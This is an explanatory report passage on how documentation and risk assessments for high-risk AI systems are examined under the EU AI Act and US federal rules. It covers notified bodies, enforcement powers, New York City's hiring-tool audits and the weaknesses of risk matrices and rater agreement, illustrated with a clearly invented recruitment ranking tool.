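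After issuing a certificate, the notified body audits the provider periodically and can enter the premises where staff develop and test the system or run more tests. The provider must report changes that could affect compliance. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five years for AI in a regulated product, though the notified body can extend it after a reassessment.

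For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in that product's law, even if the system also has an Annex III use. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name, argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that letting product laws determine which AI components are high-risk takes too little account of dangers specific to AI. They also doubt that every product procedure is suitable for assessing AI.

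Their article went to press before the Digital Omnibus took effect, and the new law addresses a small part of the problem. The European Union now requires the product procedure to include an assessment of the provider's quality management system, including the periodic audits in Annex VII. Manufacturers that may assess their own products by following harmonised standards may still do so, but only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all of the AI Act's product requirements. If those standards or specifications are still incomplete in August 2028, a manufacturer that normally assesses its own product may need a notified body.

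### What market surveillance authorities can demand

A market surveillance authority can ask for the file years after the first sale. Its powers under Article 74 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. The Omnibus postponed the duties of high-risk providers and deployers but not these powers, so the authorities will have few high-risk duties to enforce until December 2027.

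The authority can demand the documentation and the system's training, validation and test data where these are relevant and necessary for the authority's work. Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for access to source code. The authority must make a reasoned request, the code must be necessary for assessing compliance, and tests based on the provider's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

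The code might reveal little about how the ranking tool treats older applicants, because a trained model's behaviour depends mainly on the numbers it has learned. An authority would learn more by submitting CVs to the tool.

The maximum fines depend on the breach. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists them:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices
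- €15 million or 3% for most breaches by providers and deployers, including a missing or inadequate risk management system
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information

The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized enterprises. The Omnibus extended the lower limit to small mid-caps for the second and third kinds of breach. Under the original Act, for example, a software firm with 300 staff and €60 million in turnover risked a fine of up to €15 million for failing to keep a risk management system. The limit is now 3% of its turnover, or €1.8 million. For sending the authority a false test report, the limit would be €600,000.

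Besides imposing a fine, an authority can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Such an order may do more harm than a fine, because a firm with a single product could lose all its income while that product is off the market.

### The AI Office as an inspector

The Omnibus made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that developed the model. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and systems provided by certain public authorities and banks. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

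A national authority supervises the firm in the example even if the firm builds its tool on another company's model. If the model's developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would supervise it. National authorities still supervise other companies and public bodies that only use such a tool.

The European Union has empowered AI Office officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. They can also order a company to keep documents, give access to its system and explain it. To enforce such orders, the office can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. It can also make a company that broke the rules pay for the investigation.

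A company that receives a letter from the AI Office should check whether the letter is a simple request or a decision. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if it replies with incorrect or misleading information. It must reply to a decision, and it can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

### Who examines the files of US agencies

A reviewer within the US agency reads the AI impact assessment before an official accepts the risk. Vought then requires agencies to be ready to report on their safeguards in OMB's periodic accountability reviews. OMB is part of the White House, so both checks are done by the executive branch, which also wants agencies to adopt AI faster.

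Inspectors general and the GAO are less involved in the agency's plans. An inspector general works inside one agency but chooses what to investigate, while the GAO works for Congress. Both publish findings and recommendations, but neither can fine an agency or order it to switch off a system. The agency or Congress decides how to respond.

The GAO's own guide to this work, *Artificial Intelligence: An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021), covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice it recommends, the guide lists questions for managers and procedures for auditors. Under performance, for example, auditors look at the parts of a system as well as the whole. This would help with the ranking tool, where an older applicant might be ranked too low because the software misread a long CV or because it scored the CV badly.

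The framework predates M-25-21 and sets no legal requirements for agencies. An auditor can use it to plan an audit but would need to base any findings on criteria from that memo, a statute or the agency's own policy.

### Three questions about every document

Because a complete file can still be wrong, an auditor needs to check separately whether each document exists, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether it accurately describes the system in use.

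| Question | Ways to answer it | How the ranking tool could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the document exist? | Compare the file with the legal list of contents, and check dates and signatures | The firm has no test report for version 2.4 |
| Is its reasoning sound? | Recalculate results, and look for gaps between the evidence and the conclusion | The firm tested CVs for office jobs but accepted the age risk for every occupation |
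| Is it true of the system? | Rerun tests, read logs and watch people use the tool | The file describes an alert about age that customers can switch off, and most have |

An AI system can be well documented but poorly tested, or the reverse. Most of the IRS's AI uses that the inspector general examined had no testing documents, but the testing itself may still have been good.

The French manufacturer PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding a certificate from the German notified body TÜV Rheinland. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to do these things but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

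Annex VII gives notified bodies more explicit powers to run tests, but it does not mention unannounced visits, so a provider might still have time to prepare.

### How a review proceeds

Suppose an authority examines the ranking tool in 2029 after complaints from older applicants. The AI Act does not prescribe a sequence for such a review, but the following one would let the authority answer all three questions.

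The auditor first checks the file's scope and version. If the file describes version 2.3 and customers use version 2.6, the auditor needs to know what changed and which tests the firm repeated. The auditor also compares the intended purpose in the file with the firm's advertising, to catch uses that the risk assessment left out.

Next, the auditor takes a sample of hazards and follows each one to a measure, a test and a decision on the residual risk. It makes sense to include every hazard with severe consequences and a random selection of the others. A larger random sample is more likely to reveal broken records. Suppose the firm lists 60 less severe hazards, and the records for six are broken. An auditor who checks 12 at random has about a one in four chance of missing all six. Checking 24 reduces that chance to about 4%.

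The auditor then reruns an important test or watches the firm do it. The firm's report T-41 found a gap of 1.4 percentage points, but all its CVs were for office jobs. The auditor prepares 2,000 new CV pairs for nurses and bus drivers. The tool shortlists only the younger version in 90 pairs and only the older one in 40, a gap of 2.5 percentage points.

The new gap is larger than the firm's figure, but it doesn't prove that the report was wrong. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.6 points, and chance alone could explain the difference between the two tests. The auditor also can't fail the tool just because this interval extends above the firm's 2-point limit. The interval from the firm's first test, also on 2,000 pairs, extended above that limit too, even though the gap was only 1.4 points. The fair response is to demand a larger test on these occupations.

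Interviews can show whether people follow the written process. The auditor might ask a developer what happens when a release fails the age test, then ask the person who is supposed to stop the release. If their answers differ, they probably don't follow the procedure. The auditor can also ask recruiters who use the tool whether they ever read the CVs below the top five, and check their answers against the event logs.

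One good test doesn't show that the process always works. The auditor could choose three months from the past two years and ask for all the records the firm should have produced in those months, such as complaints, monitoring figures and approvals. If staff created them all in the week before the visit, that would suggest they wrote them for the auditor.

Finally, the auditor grades the findings. In management system audits, the grades are usually major failure, minor failure and suggestion for improvement. Releasing two versions without an age test would be a major failure. A correct test report with a missing signature might be a minor one if the auditor can still establish who ran the test. These grades help the firm decide what to fix first, but the AI Act does not use them, so a finding that a private auditor calls minor can still be a breach of the law.

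### Turning legal requirements into checks

An auditor also needs a way to make sure the review covers every requirement. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) lists 66 ways of checking compliance, matched to 48 specific requirements grouped under 11 broader ones. It labels each check as a *control*, which examines a process or safeguard, or a *test*, which measures how something behaves. It also records whether the check concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

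One fairness control, for example, is to confirm that the provider used a balanced data sample, and one test is to verify that it applied fairness measures to protected groups.

Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, so an auditor could complete the other 53 and still know little about what the system does to people. Some of the tests also only check whether the provider ran a test. For example, an auditor can verify that the provider measured the age gap, but would have to repeat the measurement to learn whether the figure is correct.

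The list is weakest on Article 9, where it mixes the risk assessment with the earlier decision on whether a system is high-risk. None of its nine checks on risk management covers whether the provider judged the residual risk of each hazard and of the whole system, or whether it set its thresholds before testing. Other checks, such as verifying that a company has an independent ethics committee, go beyond what the Act requires of a provider. An auditor should mark these as good practice so that failing them is not recorded as non-compliance.

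Buscemi and colleagues tried the list on a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. The trial shows how to organise evidence, but it is not a finished audit and includes no pass or fail results. Some entries describe completed work, such as stress tests with heavy simulated network traffic, while others are instructions for later work, such as adding a simpler backup in case the AI fails. The system is also an awkward legal example because, as Jacobs and colleagues explain, the AI Act currently has no conformity assessment procedure for AI that is high-risk only as part of a vehicle.

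For recruitment software, the toolkit by Punzi and colleagues is closer to what an auditor would need. The researchers worked with software and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions. They divide a recruitment system into five stages: reading the CV, turning it into numbers, scoring it, drawing up the shortlist and making the final decision. An auditor could follow one older applicant's CV through these stages to find which one led to a rejection. So far the researchers have illustrated the toolkit only with a simplified example, and they leave the measurement of how well it works to later research.

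A draft European standard, prEN 18285, may eventually make such reviews more uniform. According to VDE, it sets out phases and checkpoints for a conformity assessment and the types of evidence for each requirement of the Act.

### What usually goes wrong

No notified body has yet had to judge a file under the Act's high-risk duties, so notified bodies' experience with medical devices is the best guide to likely problems. In its guidance to manufacturers on submitting technical documentation, their association, Team-NB, describes missing information and poor organisation as common reasons for delay.

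The second problem is easier to fix than the first. A reviewer who cannot find the age test in 3,000 pages will send a question, wait for the answer and perhaps send another. An index that matches each legal requirement to a page would avoid this. These problems explain why reviews take longer, but not necessarily why devices harm patients.

### What New York City's audits found

New York City's experience with hiring software offers some evidence of how compulsory outside audits work in practice. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

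The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 27 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 27/30, or 0.9. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so the ranking tool could have excellent audit results in New York and still put older applicants at a disadvantage.

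For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit. It is impossible to tell how many of the others broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered. An employer without a report may not use such software, or may have decided that the law does not cover the software it uses.

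Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in US discrimination cases. Most hiring tools may have ratios that high. But employers with worse results could have stopped using the tool or concluded that the law didn't cover it, and their results would then be missing from the published audits.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these problems are, but they help explain why so few useful reports appeared.

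The enforcement authority also found little non-compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The comparison is persuasive because both reviews covered the same companies, although the auditors had not proved that the potential cases were violations.

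The department had also received only two complaints about such tools in about two years. When the auditors made test calls on the subject to the city's helpline, about three-quarters never reached the right department. The low number of complaints was therefore weak evidence that applicants had few problems. European authorities could make the same mistake if they wait for complaints.

### Independence and access

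Providers usually choose and pay the notified body that examines them. Jacobs and colleagues note that other scholars have criticised this arrangement because a body that refuses too many certificates might lose customers. The Act offers some protection by barring notified bodies from helping to design the systems they assess or advising the providers of those systems, and by having a public authority monitor their work. The provider's declaration that it has not applied to another notified body also makes it harder to collect several opinions and keep the most favourable one.

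Under the Omnibus, the Commission itself assigns the assessment of systems under the AI Office to a notified body. That body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the task if it performs badly. The provider still pays, but it no longer picks the assessor. This seems better than the ordinary arrangement, though it applies to few systems.

A different group of private auditors issues ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, including staff competence. It should make those certificates more reliable, but meeting it does not give a certification body the status of a notified body.

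Public auditors can lose their independence too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening. Their offices kept working, as the later reports on the IRS show, but an inspector general who can be removed so easily may be more cautious about what to investigate.

If a tool is built on a closed general-purpose model, the file an independent auditor examines may have gaps. Punzi and colleagues note that the firm remains responsible for compliance even when the model's supplier holds the missing information. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between the firm and the supplier on information, technical access and other assistance, and a breach can now lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. An auditor should ask for this agreement early, since it shows what evidence the firm can obtain.

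### Are there enough examiners?

EU member states have been slow to appoint the bodies meant to examine these documents. A week before the deadline of 2 August 2025, not all of them had formally designated their national authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. When the European Commission proposed the Omnibus that November, it cited delays in designating both the authorities and the bodies that assess conformity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, was still compiling its list of national authorities in June 2026.

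Those delays affect notified bodies because a national authority must designate them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies for AI in medical devices.

Providers can look up designated bodies in NANDO, the Commission's public database, but what each body may assess matters more than how many there are. The Omnibus added a list of codes for types of AI system and technology. For example, a company whose software recognises emotions in customers' voices would need a body designated for emotion recognition, with expertise in audio data.

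The Omnibus temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess regulated products under other EU laws to assess the AI in those products too, provided that the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can often use a single application for both laws. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end half a year before the duties for AI in products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear what a body may do while its application is pending.

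Biometric systems have no such temporary arrangement, and their deadline comes first. Their providers have just under a year before their duties begin on 2 December 2027. By comparison, certification under the EU's medical device rules has often taken more than a year.

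## How risk scores are built and where they mislead

Neither the AI Act nor M-25-21 requires a risk score, but many files will contain one, because an examiner can read a page of scores much faster than 3,000 pages of evidence. The quality of a score depends on how its grades are defined, how they are combined, and whether a second assessor would have given the same grades.

### Matrices, totals and separate scores

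The most familiar design is the *risk matrix*, a grid with probability along one side and severity along the other. An assessor grades each hazard from 1 to 5 on both scales, then either reads the colour of the matching cell or multiplies the two grades. A hazard with probability 3 and severity 4 scores 12 out of 25.

A *weighted total* combines grades for several questions or kinds of harm. The assessor multiplies each grade *s* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

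R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Suppose discrimination has a weight of 0.5, and privacy and security have weights of 0.25 each. Grades of 4, 2 and 2 then produce a total of 3. Changing the weights to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 lowers the total to 2.4, even though the system is the same. Both the scores and the weights can be highly subjective, as Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) points out.

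Canada attaches legal consequences to a similar score. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, teams running federal projects that automate decisions about people must answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the answers set the system's level, from I to IV. Level I requires basic documentation, while Level IV requires external peer review and yearly recertification.

Per-dimension scores rate each kind of harm separately. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident. These ratings show which kinds of harm an incident involved, but they are hard to use for deciding which of two systems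 to fix first.

### Scales for interference with rights

Rights-based scales assess the severity of a harm by its gravity, the number of people it affects and how reversible it is. These criteria come from the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) proposed applying them to AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a voluntary method called HUDERIA in November 2024. The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) asks users to consider four variables for each affected group and each right or other area of concern:

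- *scale*, meaning how serious the harm is, especially for people who would suffer more from it than others
- *scope*, meaning how many people it affects and for how long
- *reversibility*, meaning how far people can return to their earlier situation, and with how much effort
- *probability*

The first three together make up severity. Under HUDERIA, users decide whether and how to combine the variables, and they may use numbers, a matrix or qualitative rules. The Committee of Ministers approved the supporting materials for the method's first stage later, on 25 February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026).

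Adding the variables can hide important differences. Suppose a benefits tool sends 50,000 people a letter a week late, which an assessor grades 1 for scale, 4 for scope and 1 for difficulty of reversal. It also wrongly stops the payments of three people, who go hungry for a month until the agency corrects the mistake. The assessor grades this 4, 1 and 1. Both harms total 6, although few people would consider them equally bad. The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining the variables should account for grave harms to a few people as well as slight harms to many.

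Mantelero found a similar problem in an earlier HUDERIA index, which added severity and likelihood. The index gave severity more weight, but its designers did not explain how they chose the ratio. For example, if severity ran from 1 to 6 and likelihood from 1 to 4, a severity of 6 with a likelihood of 1 would total 7, the same as a severity of 3 with a likelihood of 4. The designers would need a reason for treating these as equal. Mantelero wants the ranges in a risk matrix to be justified too.

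### Calculating with grades

Most of these scales are *ordinal*, meaning they rank harms without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it could be twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* warns that severity labels alone do not justify treating the steps between grades as equal.

Multiplying grades relies on exactly that assumption. On a matrix with grades from 1 to 5, probability 2 × severity 4 and probability 4 × severity 2 both equal 8. Suppose a bank defines its grades for customers' losses from a faulty AI tool like this:

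| Grade | Probability within a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | €100 |
| 2 | 10% | €1,000 |
| 3 | 20% | €10,000 |
| 4 | 40% | €100,000 |
| 5 | 80% | €1,000,000 |

The first hazard has an expected loss of 10% × €100,000, or €10,000. The second has an expected loss of 40% × €1,000, or €400. Both get the same score, although the first hazard's expected loss is 25 times the second's. The matrix can also rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. A hazard with probability 5 and severity 2 scores 10, which is higher than the first hazard's score, although its expected loss is only €800.

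Averaging can also hide a severe harm. If a system scores 1 for four kinds of harm and 5 for another, its average is only 1.8. A recruitment tool that protects data perfectly but rejects almost everyone over fifty could get this score. A tool that scores 2 for every kind of harm would look worse, with an average of 2. Giving the harm with the 5 40% of the weight and the others 15% each would raise the recruitment tool's score only to 2.6.

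One remedy is to report the worst grade beside the average, or to reject any system with a grade above 3. But a system with one serious failure and a system with five can both have a worst grade of 5, so the file still needs to include the separate grades.

The same severity grade may represent different amounts of harm, depending on the kind of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks on a severity scale that covered ten kinds of harm. The top grade included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion and irreversible authoritarian rule. The researchers acknowledge that such rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. The scale also had a gap between its two highest grades, so a $50 billion loss fit neither.

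Some designs use only the order of severity ratings, which avoids having to decide how far apart the ratings are. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks affected groups by the severity of the harm they could suffer, then uses the number of incidents affecting each group to measure how concentrated the harm is. Assessors can be less precise with this method, but it depends on people reporting the incidents.

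### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, and can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. The ratings are also a poor basis for dividing a safety budget, because they do not show how much risk each measure would remove.

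Cox found that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when more frequent hazards tend to be less severe. For example, a matrix might have two grades per scale, divided at 50% for probability and at 50 out of 100 for severity. It would rate a hazard "low" if both values are below the dividing lines and "medium" if one is above.

- Hazard A has a probability of 40% and a severity of 35, so its expected risk is 14. The matrix rates it low.
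- Hazard B has a probability of 60% and a severity of 15, so its expected risk is 9. The matrix rates it medium.

If the two values added up to 75 for every hazard a company faced, every "low" hazard would have a higher expected risk than every "medium" one, so the company would do better to set its priorities at random than to follow the ratings.

Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the minimum condition Cox set for a useful risk matrix. Every hazard in the top category must have a higher expected risk than every hazard in the bottom one. If both scales start at zero, the matrix cannot give its top rating to a hazard in the lowest probability band, because that hazard might have almost no chance of happening. A company that wants to treat any possible death as a top priority, however unlikely, has to break Cox's condition.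 That may be reasonable, but the company should record the choice in its risk assessment file.

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices*, looked at public leisure activities and travel, and found that different assessors could give the same hazard very different ratings. The ratings still varied widely after lengthy reflection, because people's worldviews and beliefs differed. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants and found that matrices were not always better than text at presenting risks. People understood a matrix better if its labels reflected the real size of the steps between categories, for example 1, 10 and 100 instead of 1, 2 and 3.

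Such labels would help with the bank's table, where each severity grade is ten times the one before. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of risk matrices in the oil industry, similarly finds that people can correct some of the flaws but others seem more problematic. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and proposes replacing the grades with measured ranges and probability distributions.

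Wall (2011) observes in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that organisations keep using matrices because they are easy to use and intuitively appealing, and often defend them as the only approach available. Defenders also argue that the discussion around a matrix can be more valuable than the rating, and that a mathematical analysis of the grid leaves out the data and expertise people bring to it. This is a fair defence of using a matrix in a workshop, but a weaker defence of a file that contains the matrix without a record of the discussion, because the examiner did not hear it.

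### What the AI Act's definition leaves open

Risk scores can remain ambiguous even when measurements replace grades. Gasiola and colleagues show that each term in the AI Act's definition of risk (probability, severity and their combination) has several possible meanings.

A probability refers to a specific event, and the choice of event can greatly change the result. The researchers give the example of a weather forecast, where a 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. For AI, the event could be harm from one interaction or from at least one interaction during the year. Suppose a recruitment tool seriously misreads one CV in 10,000. The probability for a single applicant is 0.01%. If 100,000 people apply in a year and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9999^100,000,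 or more than 99.99%. Both figures are correct, but a provider that reported only the first would make the risk look negligible.

Rare events add another difficulty, because a provider may never observe them. If a firm runs 300 tests and sees no harm, it could reasonably report any of these estimates:

- 0%, which is the share of tests that caused harm
- about 0.3%, if it starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on the tests
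- up to about 1%, if it uses the upper end of a 95% confidence interval

Over 100,000 uses, these estimates would mean that zero, about 330 or up to 1,000 people are harmed. A firm that always reports the observed share has an incentive to collect little data, since fewer tests make a result of zero more likely. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

Severity is even harder to measure, because people may disagree about how serious a loss of privacy is, the harm may leave no visible trace, and some effects occur long after the AI system was used. There is also no common unit for comparing harms. An EU court awarded €400 to someone whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad, but no court could sensibly put a price on damage to democracy. The researchers conclude that assessors can still rank interferences with rights by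 severity. Courts do something similar when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case.

The simplest way to combine the two quantities is *expected risk*:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

To calculate expected risk, an assessor multiplies the probability of each possible event by its severity, then adds up the results. If there is a 30% chance of a harm with severity 1,000 and a 70% chance of no harm, the expected risk is 300. The drawback is that the score doesn't distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of a harm with severity 1,000,000 from a certain harm with severity 1, since both have an expected risk of 1.

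A regulator could instead take a *severity-first* approach and estimate probabilities only for systems that could cause sufficiently severe harm. A *probability-first* approach starts with the systems most likely to cause harm. In this invented example, a system passes the first filter if its severity is above 50 under the severity-first approach, or if its probability is above 50% under the probability-first approach. The regulator then selects those with an expected risk above 10.

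| System | Severity | Probability | Expected risk | Severity-first | Probability-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits tool | 90 | 5% | 4.5 | Not selected | Not selected |
| Recruitment tool | 80 | 20% | 16 | Selected | Not selected |
| Homework marker | 20 | 60% | 12 | Not selected | Selected |
| Loan tool | 70 | 70% | 49 | Selected | Selected |

The two approaches differ because each uses only one filter. If the regulator applied both to every system, the order would not matter. The benefits tool fails under both approaches even though it could cause the worst harm. A severity-first regulator worried about such cases needs to lower the expected-risk threshold or remove it.

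Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach. For example, the Act bans police, with exceptions, from using live remote biometric identification in public places, regardless of the probability of harm. Gasiola and colleagues combine this with a balancing analysis, in which the legislators weigh expected risk against a system's benefits and the costs of regulation. Their account is a good explanation of how the legislators sorted AI systems into categories. It is less useful to providers, because Article 9 requires them to estimate each known or foreseeable risk and does not mention benefits.

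The researchers' warning about "risk hacking" applies directly to providers. A firm that chooses its own method could define the event as a single use, report an observed rate of zero and grade severity from a typical user's viewpoint. Each choice is defensible, but together they could make a dangerous system look safe. Fixing the event, estimation method and severity grades before testing, and recording the rejected alternatives, would make this harder.

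### The objection that nobody can score a right

Gasiola and colleagues report that some legal scholars reject scoring risks to fundamental rights because they consider measuring the value of a right a contradiction in terms. These scholars argue that rights set moral limits on what companies and authorities may do, and that scoring encourages them to treat an interference with a right as something they can offset elsewhere. The European Commission stated in its 2021 impact assessment that it could not quantify the AI Act's effects on fundamental rights, at least not in monetary terms.

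The objection is convincing against totals and averages, but less so against ranking. A wrongful arrest is a more serious interference with liberty than a ten-minute delay at a border, and an authority with one inspector has to decide which complaint to investigate first, whether or not it writes the ranking down.

Rough scores can also make judgements easier to compare and challenge. If a provider grades the risk of age discrimination 2 out of 5, instead of calling it "a matter we take seriously", an equality body can ask why the score is not 4 and why last year's version had a 3. This works only if the provider also gives its reasons. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) instructs judges to rate scenarios for severity, number of people affected and plausibility, to one decimal place and without an explanation. A severity score of 3.8 looks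 precise, but a reader cannot tell from it why the score was not 3.7.

### Grades for model outputs

Chatbot developers often grade the model's replies instead of the risks of the whole system. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), for example, an AI model rates the severity of harm in mental health conversations from 1 to 5. The researchers compared its ratings of 100 conversations with the judgments of two experts, who decided only whether each conversation was harmful. Because the researchers counted every rating of 2 or more as harmful, the comparison tests how well the AI model separates a rating of 1 from higher ratings, but not whether it can tell a 3 from a 5.

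Such grades measure behaviour in tests, not harm in use. Suppose testers write 500 prompts to provoke dangerous replies, and 25 of the replies receive a 4 or 5, a failure rate of 5%. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembles those prompts, the system should give about 50 dangerous replies per million conversations. How many of those replies hurt someone depends on who reads them and what that person does next. The test could also miss harm that builds up over months of apparently harmless conversations.

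*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about mental health. The same reply may help one person and hurt another, depending on circumstances that a rater cannot see in the text. A high grade is therefore good evidence of a hazard, but a provider still needs data from actual use to estimate the risk.

### How far raters agree

Simple percentages can exaggerate agreement, because two people will sometimes choose the same grade by chance. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*:

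κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two assessors agree on 80 of 100 hazards and chance alone would produce 50 agreements, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. If each assessor rates 90% of the hazards low, chance alone would produce 82 agreements, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa slightly below zero. This is why the AI model in *MHSafeEval* could agree with experts on 78% to 87% of the conversations and still have a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39.

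Another measure, the *intraclass correlation*, is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things rated. Researchers usually call values below 0.40 poor.

People tend to disagree when they rate how harmful something could be. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models after a 90-minute training session. The intraclass correlation was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm and 0.161 for its likelihood. Replies about suicide and self-harm produced some of the widest disagreement. The severity and likelihood ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with each other, which suggests that the psychiatrists had one overall impression of danger and that multiplying two such ratings would mostly count that impression twice.

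The psychiatrists' differences were systematic. One psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5 for being clear about the limits of an AI system, and another gave 163 of those same replies a 2. The second psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while the first accepted a suggestion to seek professional help. An average of 3 would represent neither standard. Three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession, and mental health is an unusually difficult subject, but the result is a reason to be wary of averages that hide disagreement between experts.

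In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts audited 75 AI tools for medical research and gave the same overall rank to only 28 of them. The intraclass correlation of their scores was 0.30. The experts had no agreed examples to show what each score meant.

More discussion may not resolve disagreements between experts. Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round survey in which experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. The experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five severity grades instead of choosing one, so the results showed this uncertainty.

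Other tasks produce moderate agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people rate deliberately chosen borderline prompts on a four-point harm scale. Their ratings mostly differed by one grade, and kappa was 0.55 after the scale was reduced to safe or harmful. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), human raters assessed reported AI incidents and reached average kappas of 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving vehicles and 0.68 for incidents with chatbots. An AI model agreed with the humans slightly more than they agreed with one another, but the comparison involved too few raters to establish that the model was as reliable.

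Raters seem to agree most when they judge what a document contains. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), volunteers scored how thoroughly reports on AI models covered various social impacts. Two volunteers gave exactly the same score in 333 of 390 cases. For *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the AI Act's requirements. They agreed most on which were duties to produce documents and least on which pointed to AI-specific sources of risk. The studies used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the pattern is plausible because a rater can look up whether a document contains a test result.

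Better evidence can make the harder judgements more consistent. Two assessors graded the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 for *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026). They gave the same grade in 18 of 30 cases and differed by one grade in another 11. A one-grade difference matters if a company accepts controls graded 2 and rejects those graded 1. The assessors disagreed mainly when a document described a control, such as a scan for software vulnerabilities, but they could find no separate evidence that it was in force. After discussing these cases, they settled on the lower grade.

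## Whether scores meet the requirements: a worked example

Risk scores alone do not meet the EU or US requirements, though they can help organise a file that does. This section tests this on version 3.0 of the ranking tool. The tool, its customers and all their figures are invented.

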